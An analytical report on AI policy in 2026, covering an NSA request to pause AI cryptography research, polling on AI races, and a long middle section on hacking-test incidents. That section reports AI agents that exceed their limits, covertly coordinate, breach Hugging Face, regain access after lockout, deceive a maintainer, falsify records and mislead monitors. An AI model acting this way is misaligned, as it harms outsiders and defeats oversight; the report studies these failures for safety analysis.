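In 2026 the NSA again faced the problem it had faced with IBM, this time with AI models doing the mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Later discoveries were more serious, and the companies did not publish them.

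On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the report relied on unnamed sources, but *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) separately reported a request to pause and traced the private talks back to the summer. OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google had reported faster progress than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption in common use, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work and finish it.

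OpenAI had taken a similar step. In mid-November, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography, Faisal writes, citing The Information.

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks. They saw no immediate threat to the public.

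The statement did not mention a pause. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, concluded that the companies appeared to be continuing their tests. That is a natural reading, since they defended such testing as best practice, but continued testing would also be compatible with the small, supervised team that the NSA reportedly wanted. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied.

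The companies supported their position with *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), an article published the day before by Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner. Goldwasser accepted that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully and give defenders time to respond, but she opposed slowing the research itself. She argued that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that no one can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

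GCHQ's experience supports Goldwasser's argument. So do the 2026 discoveries, since two competing companies found weaknesses separately within months and a third probably could too. The 16-year secret about IBM's cipher is weaker support for the NSA's position, because far fewer people were looking then. Goldwasser's argument is less convincing about theft, because a rival could steal in a day what it might take years to rediscover. Pausing the research would reduce that danger, since there would be fewer results to steal, but it would also leave defenders ignorant of weaknesses that someone else might find.

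Even a short delay could be useful if defenders use it well. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods that are designed to withstand quantum computers and are not affected by the weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, and the critical ones sooner. Replacing the rest of the internet's encryption will take years. If rivals trail American models by several months, as recent comparisons suggest, secrecy might last long enough for defenders to protect the most important systems but not most of the others.

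The public warning also suggests that the NSA's main aim was not to use the weaknesses against foreign systems, because an agency with that aim would have had good reason to stay silent and let everyone keep the old encryption. The NSA may still benefit, because messages it recorded earlier will never get the new protection.

VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He did not name the models or explain the decisions, and no official has confirmed the claim. If it is true, the limits on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 were only the publicly known part of American policy, and the absence of a release is even weaker evidence that no better model exists.

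### How far the comparisons reach

States with a technical lead have variously sold the technology, given away a weaker version or kept it secret, so neither of the two common claims about AI describes how states generally behave. The gains they sought ranged from timber to the ability to read other countries' messages. Secrecy failed when other people could rediscover the idea, and it seems to have failed sooner when more people were trying. This suggests that secrets about AI methods would last a fairly short time.

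None of these technologies, including the jet engine and the cipher, could act on its own. Attlee's critics, the Pentagon and GCHQ all worried about what other people would do with the technology. Their decisions are therefore relevant to misuse and copying, but they are almost no help in predicting how a state would treat a system that might escape its operators' control.

These three cases cannot show how often states adopt each policy, because they were chosen to illustrate different ones. All three come from Britain and the United States, and historians can study GCHQ's secret only because the agency decided to publish it. States may have kept other discoveries that outsiders have never heard of, so the known failures of secrecy probably make it look less effective than it is.

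## Incidents that show whether an unreleased model stays under control

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government each disclosed that AI models had attacked real people or companies during cybersecurity tests. The public could not use most of these models at the time, so the incidents are a good test of the assumption that a developer can prevent a loss of control by not releasing a model.

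The models were running as agents, meaning they worked through long tasks by issuing commands to a computer and reading the results. A developer can run thousands of agents from the same model at once.

### Five levels of lost control

People use "loss of control" to mean anything from an ignored instruction to a machine takeover. An informal five-level scale makes the incidents easier to compare.

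| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The system disobeys an instruction but affects only its own test environment |
| 2 | It acts against outside people or systems but does them no real harm |
| 3 | It harms outsiders, for instance by breaking into their computers or deleting their data |
| 4 | It carries on for a while after people try to stop it |
| 5 | Nobody can stop it |

An unsuccessful attack on an outsider counts as level 2, even if only luck prevented the damage. Only level 5 meets Bengio and colleagues' strict definition of losing control.

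### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. But about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another in a service that supplied software packages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. In about five days the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of the company's servers, obtained some private data and copied four private code repositories.

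Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack largely to tasks that were too hard or impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. Most already had the right answer, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. They apparently broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's program did not check how agents obtained their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

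Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and declined to take part. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began quickly joined, often after noting that it was outside their task.

About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that only a few of its staff used. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had first called it a "pre-release" model and later "an internal-only prototype". The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to the public, but in these tests the model lacked its usual filters against hacking.

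OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were doing the same, but the staff decided they did not need to stop it. In early July the agents overloaded the package service until it failed. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, closed the security holes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had found new ways to communicate and get online.

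Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI realized only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut them off, that its own agents were probably responsible.

This incident belongs at level 3. It has one feature of level 4, because agents regained access after OpenAI had locked earlier ones out. It does not fully reach level 4, because OpenAI had restarted the tests itself and did not yet understand what the agents were doing, and the agents stopped when it did try to stop them.

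METR's account has some limits. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove confidential details, although METR says its report notes any other removals important to its conclusions. The transcripts were so long that METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyze them. METR caught no deliberate lies but could not rule them out.

### Four break-ins that Anthropic found in its records

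After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents on 30 July, in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems. In September Anthropic added a fourth and analyzed the first three in more depth:

- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
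- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to the fictional target in its instructions. It did so in four separate runs, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model got into the accounts of unrelated organizations but stopped when it recognized that they were real.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed. It then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

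All four incidents are level 3. They happened in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model, so customers probably did not have these models yet. The research model was for internal use only.

The immediate cause was human error. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and left the connection open. In July, Anthropic therefore described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehavior by the models, which repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning.

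By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It replayed the Mythos 5 incident from various points with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model usually kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. Even the research model may have stopped only by chance, because it kept attacking in most replays.

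Anthropic thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had really been offline. That is probably true, but its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. A government that asked Anthropic in the spring whether it could control these models might have received an honest but overly optimistic answer.

The January incident also went undetected for about seven months. Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company found it in August only because it was collecting transcripts for METR to review. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

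### The British test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in late July. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of 21%. The other was one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, or 3%.

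In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code and AISI found no resulting harm, so the incident is level 2. But AISI says that attacks came close to succeeding in several cases, and that only human vigilance stopped them.

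AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the models' hacking filters, so the agents did not have to escape from anything. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible. These conditions explain only part of the behavior, because in other runs the agent had what it needed to solve the challenge properly and still targeted outsiders. The activity began on 25 July. A security alert revealed it on 28 July, and AISI ended every run within an hour.

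In October, UK AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). For the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the attack rate did not fall when the researchers rewrote the model's background information to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that unambiguous evidence made the model stop. The reason might be that a sentence in a summary is easier to explain away than direct proof.

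Anthropic also ran replays. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Every replay started from a chosen point in a run that had already gone wrong, so the 83% is weak evidence about the model's behavior in ordinary work. The comparison between models is more useful and suggests that training can make a large difference.

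| Incident | Could the public use the model? | Level | How its operators found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No for the research model; yes for GPT-5.6 Sol, with filters that the test lacked | 3, with a feature of 4 | An alert on OpenAI's own network, three days after Hugging Face's announcement |
| Anthropic's four break-ins | Apparently not | 3 | Searches of old transcripts, up to seven months later |
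| AISI's test | No for Mythos 5, which only approved partners had; yes for GPT-5.6 Sol, with filters | 2 | A security alert after three days |

Nearly all of the harm came from models that the public could not use, so keeping them off the market did not prevent it. OpenAI's public products were better protected than its unreleased models. The company later found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in this kind of test. Its monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI could have monitored these tests without releasing the models, and it now requires such monitoring for its more capable models in training and tests where they can use tools.

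All of these models had orders to hack something, and Anthropic reasonably considers similar behavior unlikely in ordinary use. But that is not very reassuring about states. A state that withholds its best model for cyber operations would also be telling it to attack computers, probably with the filters off and for long periods. The state's internal use might therefore look more like these tests than like ordinary use of a commercial chatbot.

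### Why private use has risks of its own

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) gives three reasons to worry about models that a company uses internally: they can stay private for a long time, few outsiders can see what happens during that time, and they may help build their successors. The paper predates all of these incidents, which support the first two reasons fairly well.

The longer a model stays unreleased, the more time a fault has to do damage before anyone outside can report it. OpenAI's agents were improvising message boards in training by May, but the company did not shut down the whole family of research models until late July. If OpenAI had been using the models for sensitive government work, even the people harmed might not have known whom to contact.

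Only a small group at OpenAI used the research model, so few people were in a position to notice what it did. OpenAI had locked it away before METR's investigators arrived, so they could not run their own experiments on it. European incident-reporting rules may not cover it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A state program could be even more closed, because it could classify the kind of transcripts that METR read.

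The third and potentially most serious reason is that a model could pass its flaws on to its successor. A developer can use a model to write training code, produce examples for the next model to learn from and grade that model's answers. If the older model tends to cheat on hard tasks, it might, even without a secret plan, reward the same habit in its successor or miss it when checking the successor's work. Each generation could then be harder to correct than the last, especially if people were reading less of the work themselves.

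There is some evidence of the first step. OpenAI found that agents probed hidden files and system settings increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training rewarded them for it. By July it also had other models derived from the research model, which it stopped training and running on 25 July. METR did not investigate whether the research model might have influenced public products, for example by generating their training data.

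An older system can also help a newer one by leaving things behind. OpenAI and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) report that on 19 July a different internal model found a digital key stolen by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to the package service. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing to release. But nobody has shown that any model in these incidents deliberately tampered with a successor.

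### What a developer can still switch off

The best argument for withholding a model is that the developer can change its mind. If a private model misbehaves, the developer can stop it, restrict access to the weights and train a better version without asking customers. OpenAI did most of this in July and August. It also paused one stage of training for its newest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

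OpenAI needed ten days to find and stop every copy, even though all of them were on its own servers. It stopped the hacking tests soon after investigating the alert on 19 July and reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July. On 29 July it shut down one more version that it had since found running. The agents had also gained full control of one of its research clusters, a group of linked computers, before it intervened, and a developer can rely on an off switch only while it controls the computers that the model runs on.

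Retraining seems to help too. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models caused harm only after stating that the situation was a simulation. They were correct, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real situation.

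Hosted access is nearly as easy to reverse, as Anthropic's June shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed. The main difference is that a shutdown disrupts customers, which may make a host hesitate when the evidence is unclear. Trusted-partner access limits that disruption because fewer organizations depend on the model.

None of this works for published weights, because nobody can recall them. Operators can usually turn off their own copies of a downloaded model, but stopping a faulty model everywhere could require thousands of them to act, including some who do not know about the fault or do not care.

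Even removing dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did with cyberattacks, may not have a lasting effect. In October, UK AISI reported that this method worked well in open-weight biology models, but its effects did not necessarily survive further training by users. That finding concerns misuse, but further training could also undo a correction meant to stop a model from attacking outsiders.

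### Whether outsiders make a model safer

The case for release is that outsiders find faults a developer misses. AISI observed behavior in Mythos 5 that Anthropic's own checks had not predicted, and Anthropic found its January incident because METR was about to look at its records. Released models can also help contain other models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, when closed models' guardrails interfered with its work, and that GLM-5.2 helped it reconstruct about 17,600 events from the attack. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company.

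However, AISI and METR did not need a public release. AISI had permission to turn off the filters, and METR read the models' full written reasoning. Ordinary customers can do neither, so thousands of them might have used Mythos 5 without seeing the behavior AISI saw. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to get deep access after an incident so they can trace its causes. A developer could grant that access to a model it never sells.

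Wider release still adds evidence, because millions of users will try things that a small group of testers would not think of, and researchers who have the weights can study the model without the developer's permission. That independence matters most when the developer has a reason to hide a problem, as a government might if its secret model had attacked an ally by mistake.

But publishing the weights also increases the number of places where control can fail. Suppose each organization running a model has an independent 0.1% chance per year of a level 3 incident. With n organizations, the probability of at least one incident in a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 0.1% for one organization, about 10% for 100 and about 63% for 1,000. If outside scrutiny made each organization ten times safer, the figure for 1,000 would fall to about 10%, still roughly 100 times the 0.1% risk with a single operator.

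These numbers are invented, and the calculation probably exaggerates the danger by treating all operators alike. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents next to its own research systems, whereas a small firm might run three to answer customers' emails. A failure at the small firm would usually be less likely and do less damage. The scrutiny could also improve later models, including those a developer keeps private. Even so, it would have to reduce the risk per organization enormously to make up for a thousand extra operators.

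Giving independent testers deep access to a model that behaves like Mythos 5 therefore seems better for control than complete secrecy or open weights. Hosted access falls in between, because it exposes the model to many more situations, but one company can still monitor them all and turn the model off.

### What contained failures cannot measure

The first three incidents that Anthropic found involved six of about 141,000 runs, or 0.004%. In AISI's test, agents acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, about 2,000 times as often. Neither figure is a general failure rate, because the models, instructions and internet access all differed.

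The chance of an unstoppable failure is even harder to estimate. People contained all six incidents, counting Anthropic's four cases separately. But if each incident had a 39% chance of becoming impossible to stop, people would still contain all six about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). We therefore can't rule out a chance that high from this record, and the chance could also be close to zero.

The incidents come from hacking tests, and the public knows about them because organizations looked for them and disclosed them. They are therefore not a random sample, and they exclude any failure that nobody noticed. The Indian Express lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and China's Moonshot among the companies that have reported unwanted behavior by agents in recent months, so the problem is not limited to one developer.

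More capable models might also be harder to catch. METR found falsified records of the agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All of these were small experiments, and the reasoning it saw was about fooling the scoring program rather than people. Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases, but it found that one of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated.

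OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" that shows loss-of-control incidents are now possible. That description is fair, because the incident reached level 3 and the developer took more than a week to notice it. To reach level 5, a system would also have to keep running on computers that its operators could not find or shut down. None of these tests measured whether a model could do that.

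## How the wording of the question changes the answer

In 2026 pollsters repeatedly asked Americans how they weigh the dangers of AI against competition with China. The answers are hard to interpret because mentioning a race, a rival or a risk in the question may influence the answer. Researchers can measure this effect by giving randomly chosen groups different texts and comparing their answers.

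### An experiment that told everyone about a race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe reported such an experiment in the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their 2019 report on American attitudes to AI. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 people for them in June 2018, then selected 2,000 who together resembled the adult population, according to the Center's *Appendix A*.

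Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. A control group of 510 people then went straight to the questions. The others read one of three messages first:

- The nationalist message (505 people) reported that some military and technology leaders wanted much more investment to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
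- The war-risk message (493 people) warned that the two countries might rush to use military AI that they could not fully understand or control. It quoted Elon Musk on World War Three.
- The common-humanity message (492 people) gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking, who thought AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization or, with good management, a benefit to the world.

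People then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* lists each group's answers.

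| Message | Agree with military investment | Disagree with military investment | Agree with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% |

Only the war-risk message had a statistically clear effect, and only on agreement with military investment. Zhang and Dafoe's chapter reports a 27% drop in agreement, while the Center for the Governance of AI's *Executive summary* calls the same drop slight. "Slight" is the better description because the percentage depends on how the answers are numbered. The average rating fell from about 0.613 to 0.446, which is a drop of 27%. If the researchers had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the averages would have been 3.61 and 3.45, a drop of less than 5%.

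Even this effect could be partly luck. The experiment tested three messages on two statements, which makes six comparisons. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one passed the usual 5% test. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, however, so they could not search for a favourable result afterwards. The experiment could also have missed small effects, because with about 500 people in each group, two shares have to differ by roughly 6 percentage points to pass that test.

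A bigger limitation is that everyone, including the control group, read an opening that framed a race as a fact that leading analysts accepted. The experiment therefore cannot show how people would have answered if nobody had told them about a race. The opening might have affected the answers more than any of the three messages did, or not at all.

Its premise is also open to dispute. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the idea that the two countries are already racing as a narrative that has taken hold in the United States, and finds that China's public statements and behavior don't clearly suggest it wants to reach superintelligence first. This doesn't refute what the respondents read, because the 2018 text was about military AI, not superintelligence. But whether people believe in a race may affect whether they see the release of a strong model as giving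 away a lead or as ordinary trade.

### How people can want both a lead and stricter rules

In the same experiment, people who favored military investment were about as likely as anyone else to favor cooperation. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.05, where 0 means the ratings were unrelated and −1 means they were complete opposites. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* gives −0.12 for the group that read about the risk of war, so that message may have made people slightly more aware of the conflict between the two policies.

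Later polls show a similar pattern. In spring 2025, RAND, a research institute, asked 2,000 Americans to rate from 0 to 10 how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) reports that 72% chose at least 6 and 37% chose 10. A year later, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might cede its lead to China.

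Both results can be true because RAND asked how much people value leadership, while Change Research asked whether they would risk it for stricter rules. Someone who rates leadership 8 out of 10 and safety 9 can belong to both majorities. If 72% of a population rate leadership at 6 or more and 51% would risk the lead for stricter rules, at least 23% must hold both views. In a single March 2025 survey by Change Research, most voters wanted to keep America's lead, and most also wanted stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive.

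RAND's question about leadership offered no competing goal, so the answers don't support its conclusion that the public seems to regard winning the race as a top national priority. People can rate a goal highly without ranking it above others. A poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC in the fall of 2026 asked about several goals. About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly less than half said the same of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

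The answer scale and the pollster's choice of cutoff also affect the headline. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults nearly the same question as RAND but offered verbal answers (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Of those adults, 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not important at all. A journalist could accurately write that 43% of Americans consider AI leadership highly important or that 77% consider it important. RAND's 72% is close to the second figure, probably because a 6 out of 10 is a fairly mild endorsement.

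### Why a forced choice gives no fixed answer

Several pollsters have made people choose between caution and speed, with very different results. Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, and about 8 in 10 chose careful development over moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In a September 2026 Politico poll of 2,064 adults, 48% favored pausing AI development and 31% favored continuing it, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).

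In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, ran the poll that came closest to the question of release. Respondents chose between racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI and a careful approach that would prevent the release of tools useful to terrorists and foreign adversaries. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred the careful approach. This question was leading too, since few people want terrorists to have such tools.

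| Poll | Cautious option | Other option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 (TIME) | Control AI carefully and keep dangerous tools from terrorists and adversaries | Be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of each party for caution |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Move rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
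| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | Stricter rules, even if the US loses its lead | Fewer rules, to protect the lead | A majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, September 2026 (The Blaze) | Pause development to reduce risks | Continue development | 48% to 31%, with 22% unsure |

The cautious share ranges from 48% to about 80%, but we shouldn't attribute the whole difference to changing opinions or any single phrase. Politico asked about a pause, which is a stronger demand than the care Fox asked about. The Politico poll also had many undecided respondents, while Fox's two answers account for nearly everyone. Among Politico respondents who gave an opinion, 61% wanted a pause, so the undecided explain only part of the gap.

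Commentators can then add their own framing. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico passage that described Americans as split on whether slowing down was acceptable if the country might fall behind. The Blaze wrote that Americans were "on board" with pacing AI development, although fewer than half had chosen a pause.

Comparing separate polls gives weaker evidence about the effect of wording than a randomized experiment does, because the polls also differ in other ways. RAND surveyed adults, while Change Research surveyed registered voters a year later, after several generations of new models had come out. The pollsters also recruited people differently and asked different questions beforehand. In a randomized experiment, people from the same population answer at the same time and are randomly assigned one of the wordings. With 1,000 people in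 each of two groups, a difference of more than about 4.4 percentage points is good evidence that the wording changed the answers.

The evidence from ordinary polls is strongest when the same people express both views in a single survey. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, most respondents thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, yet they also wanted development to slow down. These views are compatible if respondents hoped both countries would slow down, but the published summary doesn't show whether they did.

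### Which country people imagine in the lead

Answers to a question about "the state with the best model" also depend on which state people picture. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% considered them about equal, and 33% were not sure. According to the test results described earlier, the best closed models are American and are several months ahead of the open models, most of which are Chinese.

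This impression dates back to at least 2018. In a separate part of that year's survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked half of their respondents to rate American AI research and the other half to rate China's. About 46% of the first group rated American research above average or best in the world, and 53% of the second group rated Chinese research that highly.

If a pollster asked Americans whether "a government with a better model" would release it, many might think of China when the pollster meant the United States. They might expect the two governments to behave differently, or trust one more. The pollster should name the country, and could ask half the respondents about each.

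Pew's questionnaire shows how to avoid some smaller biases. Pew Research Center (2026) reversed the order of "the U.S. is more advanced" and "China is more advanced" for some respondents, since people may favor the answer they see first. It also offered "not sure" as an answer. Without that option, some of the 33% who chose it would presumably have guessed, and the poll would have exaggerated how much people had thought about the matter.

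### Giving people arguments for both sides

A pollster can include arguments on both sides of a question instead of removing them all. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, did this with 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. One proposal was to test AI programs before companies could use them for important decisions, such as approving loans or medical claims, and to keep any program that failed out of general use.

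Respondents read a briefing, then rated how convincing they found five arguments for the proposal and five against it, presented alternately. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each opposing argument convincing. In the first pair, 83% found the supporting argument convincing and 60% found the opposing one convincing, so at least 43% found both convincing. Respondents then gave their own view, and 79% favored the proposal while 20% opposed it.

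These answers probably reflect more thought than a reaction to one sentence. But presenting equal numbers of arguments for each side doesn't guarantee that they are equally strong. A supporting argument always came first, and one supporting argument described people who lost their homes after a program wrongly accused them of fraud, which is more vivid than a warning about slower innovation. Everyone read the arguments, so we can't tell from the survey whether they changed anyone's mind. The Maryland program drew its sample from online panels that people choose to join, which may attract people with unusual views, although it weighted the answers to match the population.

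The proposal concerned software for banks and insurers, so we can learn little from the 79% about frontier models. None of these pollsters asked whether a government should publish its best model, sell access to it or keep it secret. The AI Policy Institute did find that 63% of voters wanted to make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries such as China, while 14% disagreed. But "export" could mean sending the weights abroad or letting a foreigner use a chatbot. The American order of June 2026 and China's draft rule differ sharply on this distinction.

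All of these are also surveys of Americans, and they mostly concern what the government *should* do, which may differ from what it does. President Trump, for instance, opposed slowing AI development because he feared that China would gain an advantage.

### What AI researchers expect companies to do

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers about what would happen. The 25 included seven current and four former employees of frontier AI companies, and nine academics. Half of the 20 who gave a clear view expected companies to reserve models capable of AI research for internal use.

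Field and colleagues also report that 17 of the 25 researchers (68%) in the same interviews expected such systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use at companies or governments. The two figures are compatible because a researcher can expect companies to keep more of their best models private and still think the outcome will differ from one company to the next. But a reader who saw only the 68% would get a stronger impression of agreement than one who saw only the 50%.

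The interviewers tried not to lead participants by using a broad definition of AI that automates research, so that participants could describe the future they had in mind. They then gave the transcripts to Claude one at a time to sort participants' positions into categories, and allowed it to answer "unsure". This method is quick and consistent, but a model can make systematic mistakes.

Ten participants joined through recommendations or professional contacts, so the group may overrepresent people who know each other and think alike. Even in a random sample, a result of 10 out of 20 would be compatible with a true share of about 30% to 70%.

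The researchers were talking about companies, not states. They generally used "internal" to mean that the public would not get a model, which leaves open whether government agencies would get it. Government intervention comes up in seven transcripts as a reason why companies might not manage to keep such models to themselves. One frontier-company researcher predicted that "the FBI would raid them". Field and colleagues count this among the arguments for public deployment, but a government that seized a model might well keep it. The interviews are therefore stronger evidence that companies have reasons to withhold their best models than that states would allow their public release.

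### What players do in simulated AI races

Games make people act on a choice instead of just stating an opinion. In the tabletop exercise *Intelligence Rising*, teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform the world. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024.

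Companies usually raced. They emphasized safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Teams tended to form national blocs, and stealing model weights or secret algorithms was one of the most common moves. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. When one bloc was clearly ahead, the losing side often used military force to stop the leader from deploying its system. Good outcomes almost always required coordination, but players found it hard to cooperate and often deceived each other even after signing agreements.

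The military attacks suggest that rivals may react to the prospect of a state deploying a superior system before it does so, as Katzke and Futerman predicted on theoretical grounds. However, the game's design may partly explain the attacks. Its designers built it around a race and wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so the players began with a frame much like the one in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment. Ordering an attack is also less risky for a player, who can lose only the game, than for a president, who could lose a city.

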